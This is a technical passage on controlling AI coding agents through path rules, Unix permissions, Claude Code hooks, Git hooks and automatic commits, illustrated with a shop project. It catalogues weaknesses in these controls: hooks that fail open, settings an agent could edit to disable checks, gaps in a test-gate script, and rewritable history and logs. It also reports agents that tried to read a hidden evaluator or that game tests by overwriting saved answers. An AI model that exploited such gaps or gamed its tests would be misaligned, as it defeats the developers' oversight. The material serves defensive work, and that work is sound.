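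Nearest-ancestor evaluation handles this case directly. Each rule belongs to a place in the directory tree, and a file follows the rule on its closest enclosing directory, or its own rule if it has one. Zhong and colleagues use this method in YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that applies the rules itself. It has five policies: allow, deny, ask, read-only, and "write-ask", which permits reading but asks before a write. The shop's rules could be:

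```
shop/                      read-only
shop/src/                  allow
shop/tests/                allow
shop/tests/golden/         read-only
shop/tests/golden/cart/    allow
shop/.env                  deny
```

The agent may change `tests/golden/cart/total.txt` because the nearest rule is on `cart/`, but it may not change `tests/golden/receipt.txt`, where the nearest rule is on `golden/`.

The drawback is that a later, narrower rule can undo a broad prohibition. Someone checking whether the agent can change any saved answer has to look at every rule below `tests/golden/` as well as the one on the directory. With deny-first evaluation, they only have to check the deny rule. Deny-first is therefore better when several people or organisations contribute rules, since an administrator doesn't have to know what the others have written. Nearest-ancestor rules work well when one person controls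 them all, and YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user. They are less convenient for files scattered across a project. One Claude Code pattern covers every `.env` file below a directory, while rules attached to individual paths would need an entry for each file.

### Files that control the checks

If the agent can edit `.claude/settings.json`, it can remove the rule that protects the saved answers. This violates Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof, which applies to every file that affects how the checks work or which programs run outside them.

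Claude Code has a built-in list of protected paths for this purpose. The last column of this table follows the list that Anthropic publishes:

| Control file | What someone could do by changing it | On the protected list |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Remove path rules or disconnect hooks | Yes |
| A hook script in `.claude/` | Make the check approve everything | Yes |
| A hook script in an ordinary project directory | Make the check approve everything | No |
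| `.git/config` and `.git/hooks/` | Make Git run a chosen program at the next commit | Yes |
| `.vscode/`, `.bashrc`, `.npmrc` | Affect what runs when the developer next opens an editor or terminal, or installs a package | Yes |
| `.github/workflows/` | Run a program on GitHub's servers | No |

The two entries marked "No" need their own deny rules. The easiest mistake is to protect the settings file but leave the hook script it refers to in a directory the agent can write to.

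An allow rule can't approve a write to a protected file in advance. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks a person in Manual mode, refuses in `dontAsk` mode, consults the classifier in auto mode, and allows the write in the mode that bypasses permissions. A developer who never wants the agent to edit these files should therefore add a deny rule, such as `Edit(/.claude/**)`.

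Git's own directory is harder to protect because every commit writes to it. But an ordinary commit doesn't change `.git/config` or the scripts in `.git/hooks/`, so path rules can still block writes to those. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes an agent for Git work that has shell access but may not change Git's configuration or redirect its hooks. The agent's prompt includes this prohibition, and a separate program blocks commands and file writes that match known patterns.

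Git stores its history in the same directory as its configuration, and protecting only the configuration leaves the history exposed. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite the history, so keeping it safe requires a copy somewhere else.

### What the shell can reach, and Unix permissions

As the `cargo build` example showed, a rule on a file tool doesn't by itself govern programs that the agent starts through the shell tool. Claude Code narrows this gap by applying its file rules to the shell commands it recognises and to redirections, which send a command's output to a named file. The rules still don't cover files that the command never names, such as a file that a test program opens itself or a secret file reached by a recursive search from its directory.

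On Unix, every file has an owner and a group, and nine permission bits determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. An access-control list (ACL) adds entries for other named users and groups. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks these permissions for the account that the process runs under, so they apply equally to the harness, the shell and any program that the tests start.

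The agent normally runs under the developer's own account, so the kernel can't distinguish its edits from the developer's. Making the saved answers read-only for everyone would stop a test program from overwriting them by accident, but any program running as their owner can make them writable again.

A separate account for the agent solves this. The developer could use ACLs to give that account write access to `src/` and `tests/`, read-only access to `tests/golden/`, and no access to `.env`. Unix treats renaming or deleting a directory as a change to its parent, so an account that can write to `tests/` could still move `golden/` without changing anything inside it. The developer can prevent this by setting the sticky bit on `tests/`, which stops users from renaming or deleting entries that belong to someone else, or by keeping the saved answers outside `tests/`.

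The restrictions then apply to the tests as well. If the tests need a password from `.env`, they will fail, and the developer will have to supply a test password that doesn't give access to anything important. A path rule in the harness avoids this inconvenience because it doesn't apply to the test program.

A harness can prompt a person to approve or reject a particular edit, while Unix permissions can only allow or refuse it. A harness can also treat the agent and the developer differently when they share an account. But an allow rule in the harness can't give the agent access that its account lacks. Operating-system sandboxes such as Landlock, Bubblewrap and Seatbelt can restrict one process and its children without a second account. When the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code adds the paths from its permission rules to the sandbox.

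### The defaults in six harnesses

Default permissions matter because many developers may never write their own rules. Madatha searched 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub projects and found explicit permissions in only 31 (0.5%), compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automated workflows. This is only a rough indication, because many of the agent files contained instructions for the model, where a permission rule would have no effect, and Madatha warns that the search program was fragile.

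Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six harnesses. The three middle columns concern file tools, and the last concerns the shell tool:

| Harness | Edits inside the project | Access outside the project | Rules users can add | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | By path and tool | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writes | None | On, with fallback |
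| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | By path and tool | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | By tool | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | A best-effort list of blocked files | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse | None | Optional |

"With fallback" means that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside.

The entry for Claude Code's edits is out of date for many users. Zhong and colleagues tested version 2.1.45, but from version 2.1.228, terminal sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in auto mode, while those on Enterprise plans and API keys still start in Manual mode. The other five harnesses may have changed as well, so their rows are best read as a snapshot from 2026.

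In this snapshot, only Claude Code and OpenCode could fully express the shop's rule that the agent may edit `tests/` but not `tests/golden/`. Cursor's list of blocked files might cover it, but not reliably. With the other three, the developer would need a hook or an operating-system restriction.

Strict defaults can also prevent legitimate work. In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini CLI completed 55% of simple tasks involving files outside the project, and most of its failures across the experiment occurred because it refused to leave the project directory. Copilot completed 97% of the same tasks, even though its file tools had the same default. The researchers had told the agents to use shell commands, which may explain the large difference.

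### Permission tiers

Instead of writing separate rules for every agent, an organisation can sort its agents into a few levels of access. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, has five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploration and review | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Documentation and scanning | Read, and write within declared paths | No |
| Operations | Git, automated builds and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
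| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's definition before installing it. If a scribe's definition requests the shell tool, installation fails, so the agent never starts with the wrong permissions. In Madatha's tests, the system rejected all 15 definitions that requested more than their tier allowed. Madatha says that these tests show only that the checks work on inputs built to trigger them, and that they don't measure whether the tiers prevent harm in practice.

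After installation, enforcement depends on the harness. Claude Code rejects tools that aren't on the agent's list. Madatha reports that Codex, OpenCode and two other harnesses do little or nothing to enforce permissions written in an agent's definition. Zhong and colleagues found that OpenCode supports path rules, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because those rules may belong to the harness's own settings rather than to a particular agent's definition.

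Only the scribe tier has path limits. Before a scribe writes a file, Rel(AI)Build simplifies any `.` or `..` in the path, then checks that the result begins with one of the declared paths. The published procedure doesn't resolve symbolic links, so it would treat `src/samples/receipt.txt` as a file in `src/` even if `samples` were a link to the saved answers.

A scribe has no shell, so it can't get around its path limit by starting another program, but it also can't run the tests. The shop's agent has to run them to repair the cart, so it must be a specialist, and specialists have no path limit. The developer would still need the rule for `tests/golden/`, along with a safeguard for the files the test program writes.

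## Hooks that run a check before and after each tool call

A hook can enforce the shop's rule that the agent may commit only after the tests pass, which path rules can't express. Because a hook is a program, it can read files, run the tests or look up what happened earlier, and its output can block a tool call. Claude Code is again the main example, because Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains how a hook blocks a call and what happens when the hook breaks.

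### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent tries to make the cart test pass by changing the saved receipt in `tests/golden/`. The developer has put this hook in `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/golden.py"],
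            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The hook runs a short script, `golden.py`:

```python
import json, os, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
path = os.path.realpath(call["tool_input"]["file_path"])

if "/tests/golden/" in path:
    print("These are saved answers. Repair the code in src/ instead.",
          file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The attempted edit then goes through these steps:

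1. The model requests an Edit call. This triggers the `PreToolUse` event, which comes before every tool call.
2. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher, `Edit|Write`. The name matches, so the script starts. It wouldn't start for a Read call.
3. Claude Code sends the script a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data.
4. The script resolves any links in the path, finds `/tests/golden/` in the result, prints a reason and ends with exit code 2. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes.
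5. Claude Code cancels the edit and gives the model the script's message as the result of the call. The receipt stays as it was, and the model can go back to the cart code.

The JSON in step 3 looks like this, with a few fields left out:

```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "cwd": "/home/dev/shop",
  "permission_mode": "auto",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": {
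    "file_path": "/home/dev/shop/tests/golden/receipt.txt",
    "old_string": "Total: 12.00",
    "new_string": "Total: 10.80"
  }
}
```

For an edit to `src/cart.js`, the script ends with code 0 and prints nothing, so the path rules and the permission mode still determine whether the edit is allowed, as they would without a hook. For more control, a hook can print a decision in JSON: `allow` skips the permission prompt, `ask` brings one up, and `deny` refuses the call. Deny and ask rules still apply after an `allow`, and if several hooks return different decisions, a refusal overrides the others.

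For a fixed directory like this one, the deny rule `Edit(/tests/golden/**)` is simpler, and Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for hard prohibitions. The hook's main advantage here is that it can send the model instructions on what to do instead.

### Which events can block

Claude Code has about thirty hook events. These five matter most for overseeing an agent:

| Event | When it happens | Effect of exit code 2 |
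|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Blocks the call |
| `PermissionRequest` | When Claude Code is about to ask for permission | None, but the hook can refuse through its JSON output |
| `PostToolUse` | After a call succeeds | Sends the script's message to the model |
| `PostToolUseFailure` | After a call fails | Sends the script's message to the model |
| `Stop` | When the model finishes responding | Makes the agent continue |

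A `PostToolUse` hook runs too late to prevent an edit, but it works well for running a linter. If the linter finds a forbidden pattern, the model receives the error message and can correct the file. The event can also trigger an automatic commit.

A `Stop` hook can prevent the agent from finishing before the tests have run. If an error from the model's server ends the turn, Claude Code triggers the `StopFailure` event instead, which can't block anything.

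A hook also has no effect on actions outside its event and matcher. When a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the contents without a tool call, so a `PreToolUse` hook on Read can't block a mention of `.env`, but a Read deny rule can. On Windows machines without Git Bash, Claude Code runs commands through a PowerShell tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. `golden.py` would run on Windows but never find a match, because Windows paths contain backslashes.

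### A hook that remembers whether the tests passed

Claude Code starts a new process each time it runs a command hook, so the script has to save anything it needs later. The script below, `gate.py`, stores the "tested" or "untested" state from the earlier table in two files. The developer registers it for the `Bash` tool under both `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`.

```python
import hashlib, json, os, re, sys
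from pathlib import Path

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
before = call["hook_event_name"] == "PreToolUse"
command = call["tool_input"]["command"]
background = call["tool_input"].get("run_in_background")

root = Path(os.environ["CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"])
store = Path.home() / ".shop-gate"
store.mkdir(exist_ok=True)

def fingerprint():
    total = hashlib.sha256()
    for folder in ("src", "tests"):
        for file in sorted((root / folder).rglob("*")):
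            if file.is_file():
                total.update(str(file).encode())
                total.update(hashlib.sha256(file.read_bytes()).digest())
    return total.hexdigest()

def saved(name):
    file = store / name
    return file.read_text() if file.exists() else None

now = fingerprint()

if command == "npm test" and not background:
    if before:
        (store / "started").write_text(now)
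    elif now == saved("started"):
        (store / "tested").write_text(now)
elif before and re.search(r"\bgit\b.*\bcommit\b", command, re.S):
    if now != saved("tested"):
        print("Run npm test on the current code first.", file=sys.stderr)
        sys.exit(2)
```

The script computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any file in `src/` or `tests/` changes. It saves one fingerprint before the tests start. If the tests pass and the files are still the same, it saves that fingerprint as "tested". When the agent tries to commit, the script computes the fingerprint again and refuses the commit if it differs from the tested one.

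Comparing files is more reliable than counting edits because a code formatter that the agent runs from the shell changes the fingerprint, even though the harness never receives an Edit call. If nothing has passed yet, the script has no saved fingerprint and refuses.

The script accepts only the exact command `npm test`, because if the agent sent the test output through another program to shorten it, the shell could report success even though a test had failed. The script also ignores tests started in the background, because Claude Code reports such a call as finished before the tests finish.

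Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, makes the same point about evidence in general, noting that a correct test result can belong to the wrong commit. The system Koch proposes therefore accepts a result only for the exact version it came from, identified by a fingerprint, and only under the policy in force at the time.

By that standard, `gate.py` still has gaps:

- It recognises a commit by the text of the command, so it doesn't detect one inside a script.
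- Git commits the versions of files that someone has staged, meaning marked for the next commit. These can differ from the versions on disk that the tests used.
- If the test program rewrites a saved answer, the fingerprints differ and the run doesn't count. But a second run would start with the new answer and pass.
- It fingerprints the directory where the session started. If the agent moves to a worktree, an extra working directory attached to the same repository, the script checks the wrong copy.

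The agent's shell commands can also change the saved state in `~/.shop-gate` unless a sandbox blocks writes to that directory. An HTTP hook can instead send the JSON to a web service that runs under a separate account and stores the state.

### When the hook itself breaks

On Unix, programs conventionally return 1 when something goes wrong. Claude Code doesn't treat 1 as a refusal, so a script that crashes can let through the very call it should have stopped. Python, for example, returns 1 after an unhandled error. The table shows what happens to a call under `PreToolUse`:

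| What the hook does | By default | With `onFailure` set to `block` |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 with no output | Continue | Continue |
| Returns 2 | Block | Block |
| Returns 1 with an error message | Continue | Block |
| Can't start | Continue | Block |
| Prints invalid JSON and returns 0 | Continue | Block |
| Runs past its time limit | Continue | Block |

"Continue" means that the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks, which may still refuse it.

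Hooks therefore fail open by default. Version 2.1.295 added the `onFailure` setting, which works for hooks that run a command or call a web address. A developer with an older version can make the script catch its own errors and return 2, but that doesn't help if the script never starts or takes too long.

Most command hooks have a time limit of ten minutes. That is plenty for `golden.py`, but a hook that ran a large test suite before every commit could exceed it. A developer who wants such a hook should raise the limit as well as set `onFailure`. Hooks that run in the background can't block a tool call, because the agent doesn't wait for them.

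Failing closed has a drawback too. If a broken hook blocks every shell command, the agent can't run the tests, and an overnight session achieves nothing. That risk is acceptable for a hook protecting `.env`, where a single mistake can't be undone, but it makes little sense for a hook that only tidies the formatting.

`onFailure` has no effect on `Stop` hooks. Blocking there would send the agent back to work, and it can't repair a hook that won't run. Similarly, when a `Stop` hook returns 2 because a file is missing, Claude Code treats this as an ordinary error and lets the agent finish. Otherwise a mistyped file name could keep the agent working indefinitely.

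The simplest way to check a hook is to break it on purpose. Anthropic suggests leaving out the hook's script and asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`. If `ls` runs, the hook fails open, meaning it allows tool calls when its check can't run.

### Hooks that change a call or ask a model

A `PreToolUse` hook can replace a tool's input before the tool runs. For example, if the test program has an option that stops it from updating saved answers, the hook could add that option to `npm test`. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the new input, so a rule that allows exactly `npm test` would not match the longer command. Hooks can also route commands into YoloFS.

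In auto mode, the classifier may already have reviewed the original input when a hook changes it, so Claude Code sometimes refuses the changed call. The model can then request the changed version itself, and the classifier reviews that request. If the hook tries to change the repeated call again, Claude Code ignores the change, so the command that runs is the one the classifier reviewed.

A hook can also use a language model to make its decision. A prompt hook sends the details of the tool call to a Claude model, which returns a single answer. An agent hook starts another agent that can read and search files before answering, although Anthropic still calls this type experimental.

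Hooks that use a model can judge things that no script can. For example, the model could often tell from the changes whether the agent had repaired the cart or merely made the test pass. But the same change might pass one day and fail the next, and prompt injection could influence the answer. These hooks also lack the `onFailure` setting. They are therefore best used to refuse calls that the fixed rules would allow. If the model wrongly refuses a call, the agent loses some time, whereas a wrong `allow` can remove the last check before the action.

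### What a log of tool calls shows

A developer can log tool calls without blocking them by registering a script for `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` and `PostToolUseFailure`. The script receives each request before the call and the result afterwards. The record includes the tool, its full input, the session, the permission mode and, if a subagent made the call, which one. Because the script logs the request before the call, the entry survives even if the command crashes the machine.

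The log should go somewhere the agent can't write. A file in the developer's home directory helps with ordinary debugging, but it is weak evidence about an agent that could have edited it. An HTTP hook can send each entry to a server that only accepts additions. By default, the agent continues if the server is unreachable, which leaves gaps in the log. Setting `onFailure` to `block` on the `PreToolUse` hook prevents unlogged requests, but it also stops the agent whenever the server is down. Read access to the log should be restricted too, since the input of a Write call contains the whole text of the file.

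Like the session transcript, even a complete, untampered log contains only requests and reported results. If `npm test` rewrites `tests/golden/receipt.txt`, the change may not appear in the log.

Claude Code can narrow this gap by giving `PostToolUse` hooks a list of the files that a shell command changed in a Git repository. The list may be switched off, depending on the settings and the permission mode. It would usually include the rewritten receipt but not the orders database, because it leaves out files that Git ignores. It can also miss changes or include changes made by another program. Anthropic advises using the list to decide what to review, not to enforce a policy.

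Another partial solution is the `FileChanged` event, which triggers a hook when a chosen file changes on disk, whichever program changed it. The hook can't block the change because it runs afterward. Reading a file doesn't trigger the event, so the hook gives no warning if a program copies the passwords out of `.env`.

A log can also make a harmful action look normal. Anthropic points out that if text planted in a tool's output leads an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Koch warns that an authentic record doesn't prove that the result met the requirements or that the agent had the authority to act. An investigator needs to compare the log with the task the developer set and with the state of the files.

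### Hooks that arrive with a repository

Claude Code reads hooks from the project's shared settings file, so anyone who can change that file can choose a program to run on other developers' machines with those developers' permissions.

This caused a vulnerability in Claude Code, which used to read project settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic describes a developer who downloads a repository to review someone's proposed change. If an attacker had put a hook in the repository's settings, the hook ran before the developer had agreed to anything. This was the most direct of three similar flaws reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. The fix for all three was to wait until the developer accepts the trust prompt before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

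Unattended sessions are still a concern because they never show the prompt. A skill (a packaged set of instructions for the agent) can include its own hooks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code activates a project skill's hooks when a person or the agent uses the skill, even in an unattended session in an untrusted folder. Someone running an agent overnight on unfamiliar code should therefore read the project's hooks first or switch them off.

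The `disableAllHooks` setting turns off every hook, but if the developer puts it in their personal settings, the project's settings can override it. Setting it on the command line takes precedence over the project's settings. An administrator can also block all hooks except those in the organisation's managed settings and those in plugins the organisation requires.

An agent that could edit the project's settings could use the same setting to switch off `golden.py` and `gate.py`, and Claude Code normally picks up changes to hooks without a restart. The deny rule for `.claude/` therefore matters too. Hooks in managed settings are safer, because nothing outside those settings can disable them.

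### Git hooks

Git has its own hooks, which are separate from the harness's. Git runs them at Git events, whoever or whatever caused the event.

| | Harness hook | Local Git hook | Server-side Git hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before or after an agent's tool call | When Git commits or pushes on the developer's machine | When the server receives a push |
| What it covers | Calls by agents in that harness | Commits by any program, including scripts | Pushes from any machine |
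| What it misses | Actions of a program after it starts | Changes that nobody commits | Changes that nobody pushes |
| Who can alter it | Anyone who can edit the settings or the script | Anyone who can edit the repository's Git files | Only someone with access to the server |

A local Git hook called `pre-commit` catches one of the cases that `gate.py` misses. If the agent starts a script that makes a commit, the harness receives only the name of the script, but Git still runs `pre-commit` before recording the commit. Git cancels the commit if the hook returns anything except 0, so a crash in the hook also blocks the commit. If the hook is missing, Git records the commit without the check.

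Local Git hooks work well as reminders for a cooperative agent, but they aren't a secure boundary. Git normally stores them in `.git/hooks/`, where a shell command running as the developer can change them. Git also doesn't copy them when somebody clones the repository, and it lets a person or program skip `pre-commit`.

A server-side hook is harder to tamper with because it runs on another machine. Before the server accepts a push, the hook can reject any commit that changes `tests/golden/`, however the change was made. The server can also test a clean copy of exactly what the agent committed, which solves the problem of staged files. But a server-side hook can't stop the agent from reading `.env` or deleting the orders database, since neither involves a push.

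### The hook layer in EvoTrias

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a research system in which several coding agents work at once, writing successive versions of a program, and a separate evaluator scores each version. An agent that read the evaluator's code could tailor its program to the test cases, so the system's hooks try to stop agents from reading it.

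Each event starts a short-lived process that receives JSON, as in Claude Code. A dispatcher inside the process finds the handlers registered for that event and runs them in priority order. For a tool call, it identifies the calling agent and applies the rules for that agent's role. A single refusal blocks the call, and a call that no rule covers goes to the harness's own permission checks.

One set of rules stops agents from reading or searching the evaluator's code. It also limits their shell commands to running the evaluator and creating directories for their own attempts. Another set lets each agent read its own results and the earlier programs assigned to it, but nothing else from other tasks. Ai and colleagues reproduce a log entry for each set. In one, an agent tried to open the evaluator's code, although its prompt had forbidden this. In the other, an agent tried to read the scores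 of a task that the system hadn't assigned to it. The hooks blocked both calls and returned the reason to the agents.

Hooks also maintain the task ledger, so an agent can't mark its own task as complete. When an agent stops, a hook checks the record of evaluated attempts and enters "completed" only if an attempt succeeded. A hook also adds the task number to the request that starts an agent, so the agent doesn't choose its own. If the coordinating agent starts more agents than the budget allows, the extra ones get no number and use none of the budget.

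Several hooks may try to update the ledger at the same time, so each one locks it first. The shop's `gate.py` has no lock, which is fine for one agent but could cause errors if two agents ran the tests at once.

The layer's weak point is its response to errors. If a handler fails, the dispatcher logs the error, skips that handler and runs the others. Ai and colleagues chose this so that one faulty rule can't disable the whole layer. This is reasonable for the ledger, but a fault in the rule that protects the evaluator removes the protection for that call unless another rule happens to refuse it. If the dispatch times out, no handler runs. It would be safer to treat a failed permission handler as a refusal and to skip failed handlers only when they do nothing but update records.

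The hooks also can't check what happens inside the one important command they allow. The evaluator has to run the program the agent wrote, and that program opens files without making a tool call. When the benchmark permits it, EvoTrias puts the evaluator in an isolated service, and this isolation matters more than the hooks for this risk.

An experiment by Ai and colleagues suggests that hiding the evaluator's code from agents is worthwhile. They compared three agent set-ups with and without access to the code on a signal-processing task. Access raised the score by 0.093 on average on the original test cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise, apparently because the agents had fitted their programs partly to the visible cases. Each configuration had only three runs. The comparison also removed the protected evaluator as a whole, so it can't show how much the hooks contributed.

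### Hooks in other harnesses

Several other harnesses have hooks with similar purposes. Koch compared the public documentation of ten coding agents, not including Gemini CLI, in a review that closed in September 2026:

| Harness | Documented uses of hooks |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | Block a tool call, stop the agent from finishing, require tests or linting, log activity |
| GitHub Copilot | Approve or refuse a tool call, scan for secrets, enforce validation rules, keep an audit log |
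| Codex | Work alongside its sandbox, permission profiles and approvals |
| Cursor and Windsurf | Run around tool calls, commands, file access, prompts and the end of a turn |

Similar hooks can behave differently in different harnesses. EvoTrias runs on both Claude Code and OpenCode, and Ai and colleagues found that the event OpenCode sends after a tool call contains the tool's original input, even if a hook changed it before the call ran. If a hook did change a command, a log based only on that event would show the original instead of the command that ran. A developer who moves `golden.py` to another harness therefore needs to adapt its input and output, and should then crash it on purpose to check whether the harness still allows the edit.

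## Automatic commits and worktrees for recording, undoing and separating changes

A hook can block a direct edit to a saved receipt, but if the test program rewrites the file, the developer needs the old version back. Git has that version only if someone committed it before the change. With automatic commits, nobody has to remember to commit the file.

### What a commit stores

Git stores a project as objects. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the names in one directory, with the blob or subtree for each. A commit points to the tree for the project's top directory, so it is a snapshot of every tracked file. Git works out a diff afterwards by comparing two snapshots.

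A commit in the shop project might look like this, with the IDs shortened:

```
tree 8d3f1c2
parent 41b7e09
author Shop Agent <agent@shop.example> 1790000000 +0000
committer Shop Agent <agent@shop.example> 1790000000 +0000

Apply the discount before tax
```

The parent is the previous commit. The author made the change and the committer saved it. The long number is the time in seconds since 1970, and the last line is the commit message.

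According to *Git's Core Data Model*, every object's ID is a hash of its contents, and Git never changes an object once it exists. A hash is a fingerprint like the ones `gate.py` computes, so any change to the data produces a different ID. Since a commit's contents include its parent's ID, each ID depends on the whole history before it:

```
ID of commit n = hash(tree n, ID of commit n−1, author, committer, message n)
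```

Frequent commits take up little space because they share the blobs of unchanged files. If the agent edits only `src/cart.js`, the next commit adds four objects: the new version of the file, new trees for `src/` and the top directory, and the commit itself.

### What the chain of hashes reveals

Changing an old commit changes its ID and the ID of every commit after it. Suppose the agent's session produced five commits and a program later alters the second. Git can't change an existing commit, so the program has to create a replacement, which gets a new ID. The third commit still lists the old commit's ID as its parent, so it has to be replaced too, and so do the fourth and fifth.

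This alone doesn't expose the tampering. Once the program has rebuilt all four commits and moved the branch to the new fifth one, the history is consistent, and someone seeing it for the first time has no reason to doubt it. A developer who wrote down the fifth commit's original ID would notice that it had changed, but the ID has to be stored somewhere the program can't write.

According to a Git textbook from Packt, the same property lets someone with a trusted hash download the objects from an untrusted source and check that nobody has modified them.

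### How often to commit

More frequent commits let a reviewer reconstruct more of what happened:

| Commit after each | What a reviewer can reconstruct | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The changes the file tools made, in order | Which shell command changed a file |
| Tool call | The changes that followed each call, including shell commands | The order of events inside one long command |
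| Turn | The changes between two responses from the model | Which of several calls in the same turn made a change |
| Session | The total change | The order of the work and any abandoned attempts |

For an overnight run, committing after each tool call is usually the best choice. If `npm test` rewrites a saved answer, the change appears in its own commit, which a hook can label with the command that ran before it. The hook has to run after failed calls too, since a command can change files and then fail. Changes made by a program running in the background can still be labeled with the wrong command, because they go into whichever commit comes next.

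Frequent commits may capture code that doesn't run, such as the first two commits of a change that involves three files. Hundreds of these would make the project's main history hard to read, so the developer can let them accumulate on a separate branch and combine them into one commit when merging.

A separate branch also resolves the conflict between automatic commits and the shop's rule that the agent may commit only after the tests pass. Automatic commits can't wait for the tests, because a useful record has to include broken states. If they go to the agent's own branch, the developer can require the tests to pass before merging that branch rather than before each commit.

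### Aider's commits

Aider, an open-source coding agent that runs in the terminal, commits after every edit. According to Aider's *Git integration*, if a file already has uncommitted changes, Aider commits them separately before editing it. This saves the developer's unfinished work, and the next diff contains only the agent's change.

Aider's `/diff` command shows everything that has changed since the developer's last message, and `/undo` discards the last change. When Aider commits changes it wrote, it adds "(aider)" after both the author's and the committer's name. When it commits changes the developer had already made, it adds the label only after the committer's name.

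Aider skips Git's `pre-commit` hook by default, though developers can change this setting. The default makes sense for recording work in progress, since a hook that rejected broken code would leave gaps in the record. But a project that relies on the hook to catch passwords or failing tests then needs another check before merging Aider's commits.

### Checkpoints in current agents

Claude Code keeps its checkpoints separate from the project's Git history. It creates a checkpoint for each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints. By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

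One checkpoint per prompt suits a conversation, where the developer can go back to just before a bad request, but it is much less useful for a long unattended run. If the developer types one prompt in the evening and the agent works until morning, the only checkpoint is from before the work began, so restoring the code discards the whole night's edits. Developers who build their own programs with Anthropic's Agent SDK have more control. Anthropic's *file checkpointing* describes a program that saves several restore points in a session, so the user can keep the code from one turn and undo the tests from the next.

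The larger limitation is that checkpoints cover edits by the file tools but not changes by shell commands. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limitation in another coding agent, where restoring a checkpoint doesn't recover files that the agent deleted or renamed with a shell command. In Claude Code, restoring also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (extra agents that the main one starts) and skips files that are links. Anthropic says that checkpoints are for quick recovery within a session and don't replace version control.

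A harness can capture changes made through the shell by keeping its checkpoints in a second, hidden Git repository outside the project. Each checkpoint commits the whole project directory, so it includes changes made by any program, and the checkpoints stay out of the project's own history. The hidden repository still misses changes outside the project, and it misses ignored files if it uses the same `.gitignore`. Like the main repository, it needs protection from the agent's shell.

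### Finding and undoing a harmful change

Suppose the shop's agent worked overnight on its own branch, and a hook committed after every tool call that changed a file. The test program is set to update saved answers automatically. In the morning, the branch has five new commits:

| Commit | Tool call | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `src/cart.js` | Repairs the discount, so the cart test can pass |
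| 2 | Edit `tests/cart.test.js` | Adds a test for two discounts |
| 3 | Edit `src/receipt.js` | Tidies up the formatting and accidentally drops the delivery charge |
| 4 | Run `npm test` | Rewrites `tests/golden/receipt.txt` without the delivery charge |
| 5 | Edit `src/cart.js` | Renames some variables |

All the tests pass because the saved receipt now contains the same mistake as the code. The developer prints a receipt and notices that the delivery charge is missing.

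With five commits, reading every diff is easy. With hundreds, the developer can use bisection, which repeatedly tests a commit near the middle of the range and discards the half that can't contain the fault. The test suite is no use for this, because it passes at commit 5. The developer instead writes a short script that prints a receipt and returns 0 if the delivery charge is there and 1 if it isn't. The script goes outside the repository so that it stays the same while Git switches between versions:

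```
git bisect start <commit 5> <last commit before the session>
git bisect run ../check-receipt.sh
```

Suppose Git tests commit 3 first. The script returns 1, so the fault appeared at commit 3 or earlier. Git then tests commit 2 and the script returns 0, so commit 3 introduced the fault. Five commits need at most three runs, and a thousand need about ten. The method relies on the fault staying once it appears, and it works badly if many commits contain code that doesn't run.

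There are two ways to undo the damage. A revert adds a new commit that reverses the changes in an old one:

```
git revert <commit 4> <commit 3>
```

This restores the saved receipt and the delivery charge and keeps the repaired discount, the new test and the renamed variables. Both commits need reverting because if the developer reverted only commit 3, the code would print the correct receipt, but the saved receipt would still be wrong.

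A reset moves the branch back to an earlier commit:

```
git branch overnight-record
git reset --hard <commit 2>
```

The project is now as it was after commit 2. A hard reset is simpler than a revert when everything after a certain point is bad, but here it also removes the harmless changes in commit 5. It also overwrites uncommitted changes to tracked files. The first line creates a second branch that still points to commit 5, so the full record survives.

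In some of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users only needed to restore a file from Git, while in others they lost work because they hadn't committed it. Automatic commits help most with the second group, provided that Git tracks the files.

### What the Git record misses

Several kinds of action leave no trace in a commit:

| Event in the shop | Why Git has no record | What might show it |
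|---|---|---|
| A test run deletes customers from `data/orders.db` | Git ignores the file | A database backup |
| An install script changes `~/.bashrc` | The file is outside the repository | A backup of the home directory |
| A program reads `.env` | Reading doesn't change a file | An operating-system log of file accesses |
| A program uploads data to a server | Network traffic isn't part of the project | A network proxy's log |
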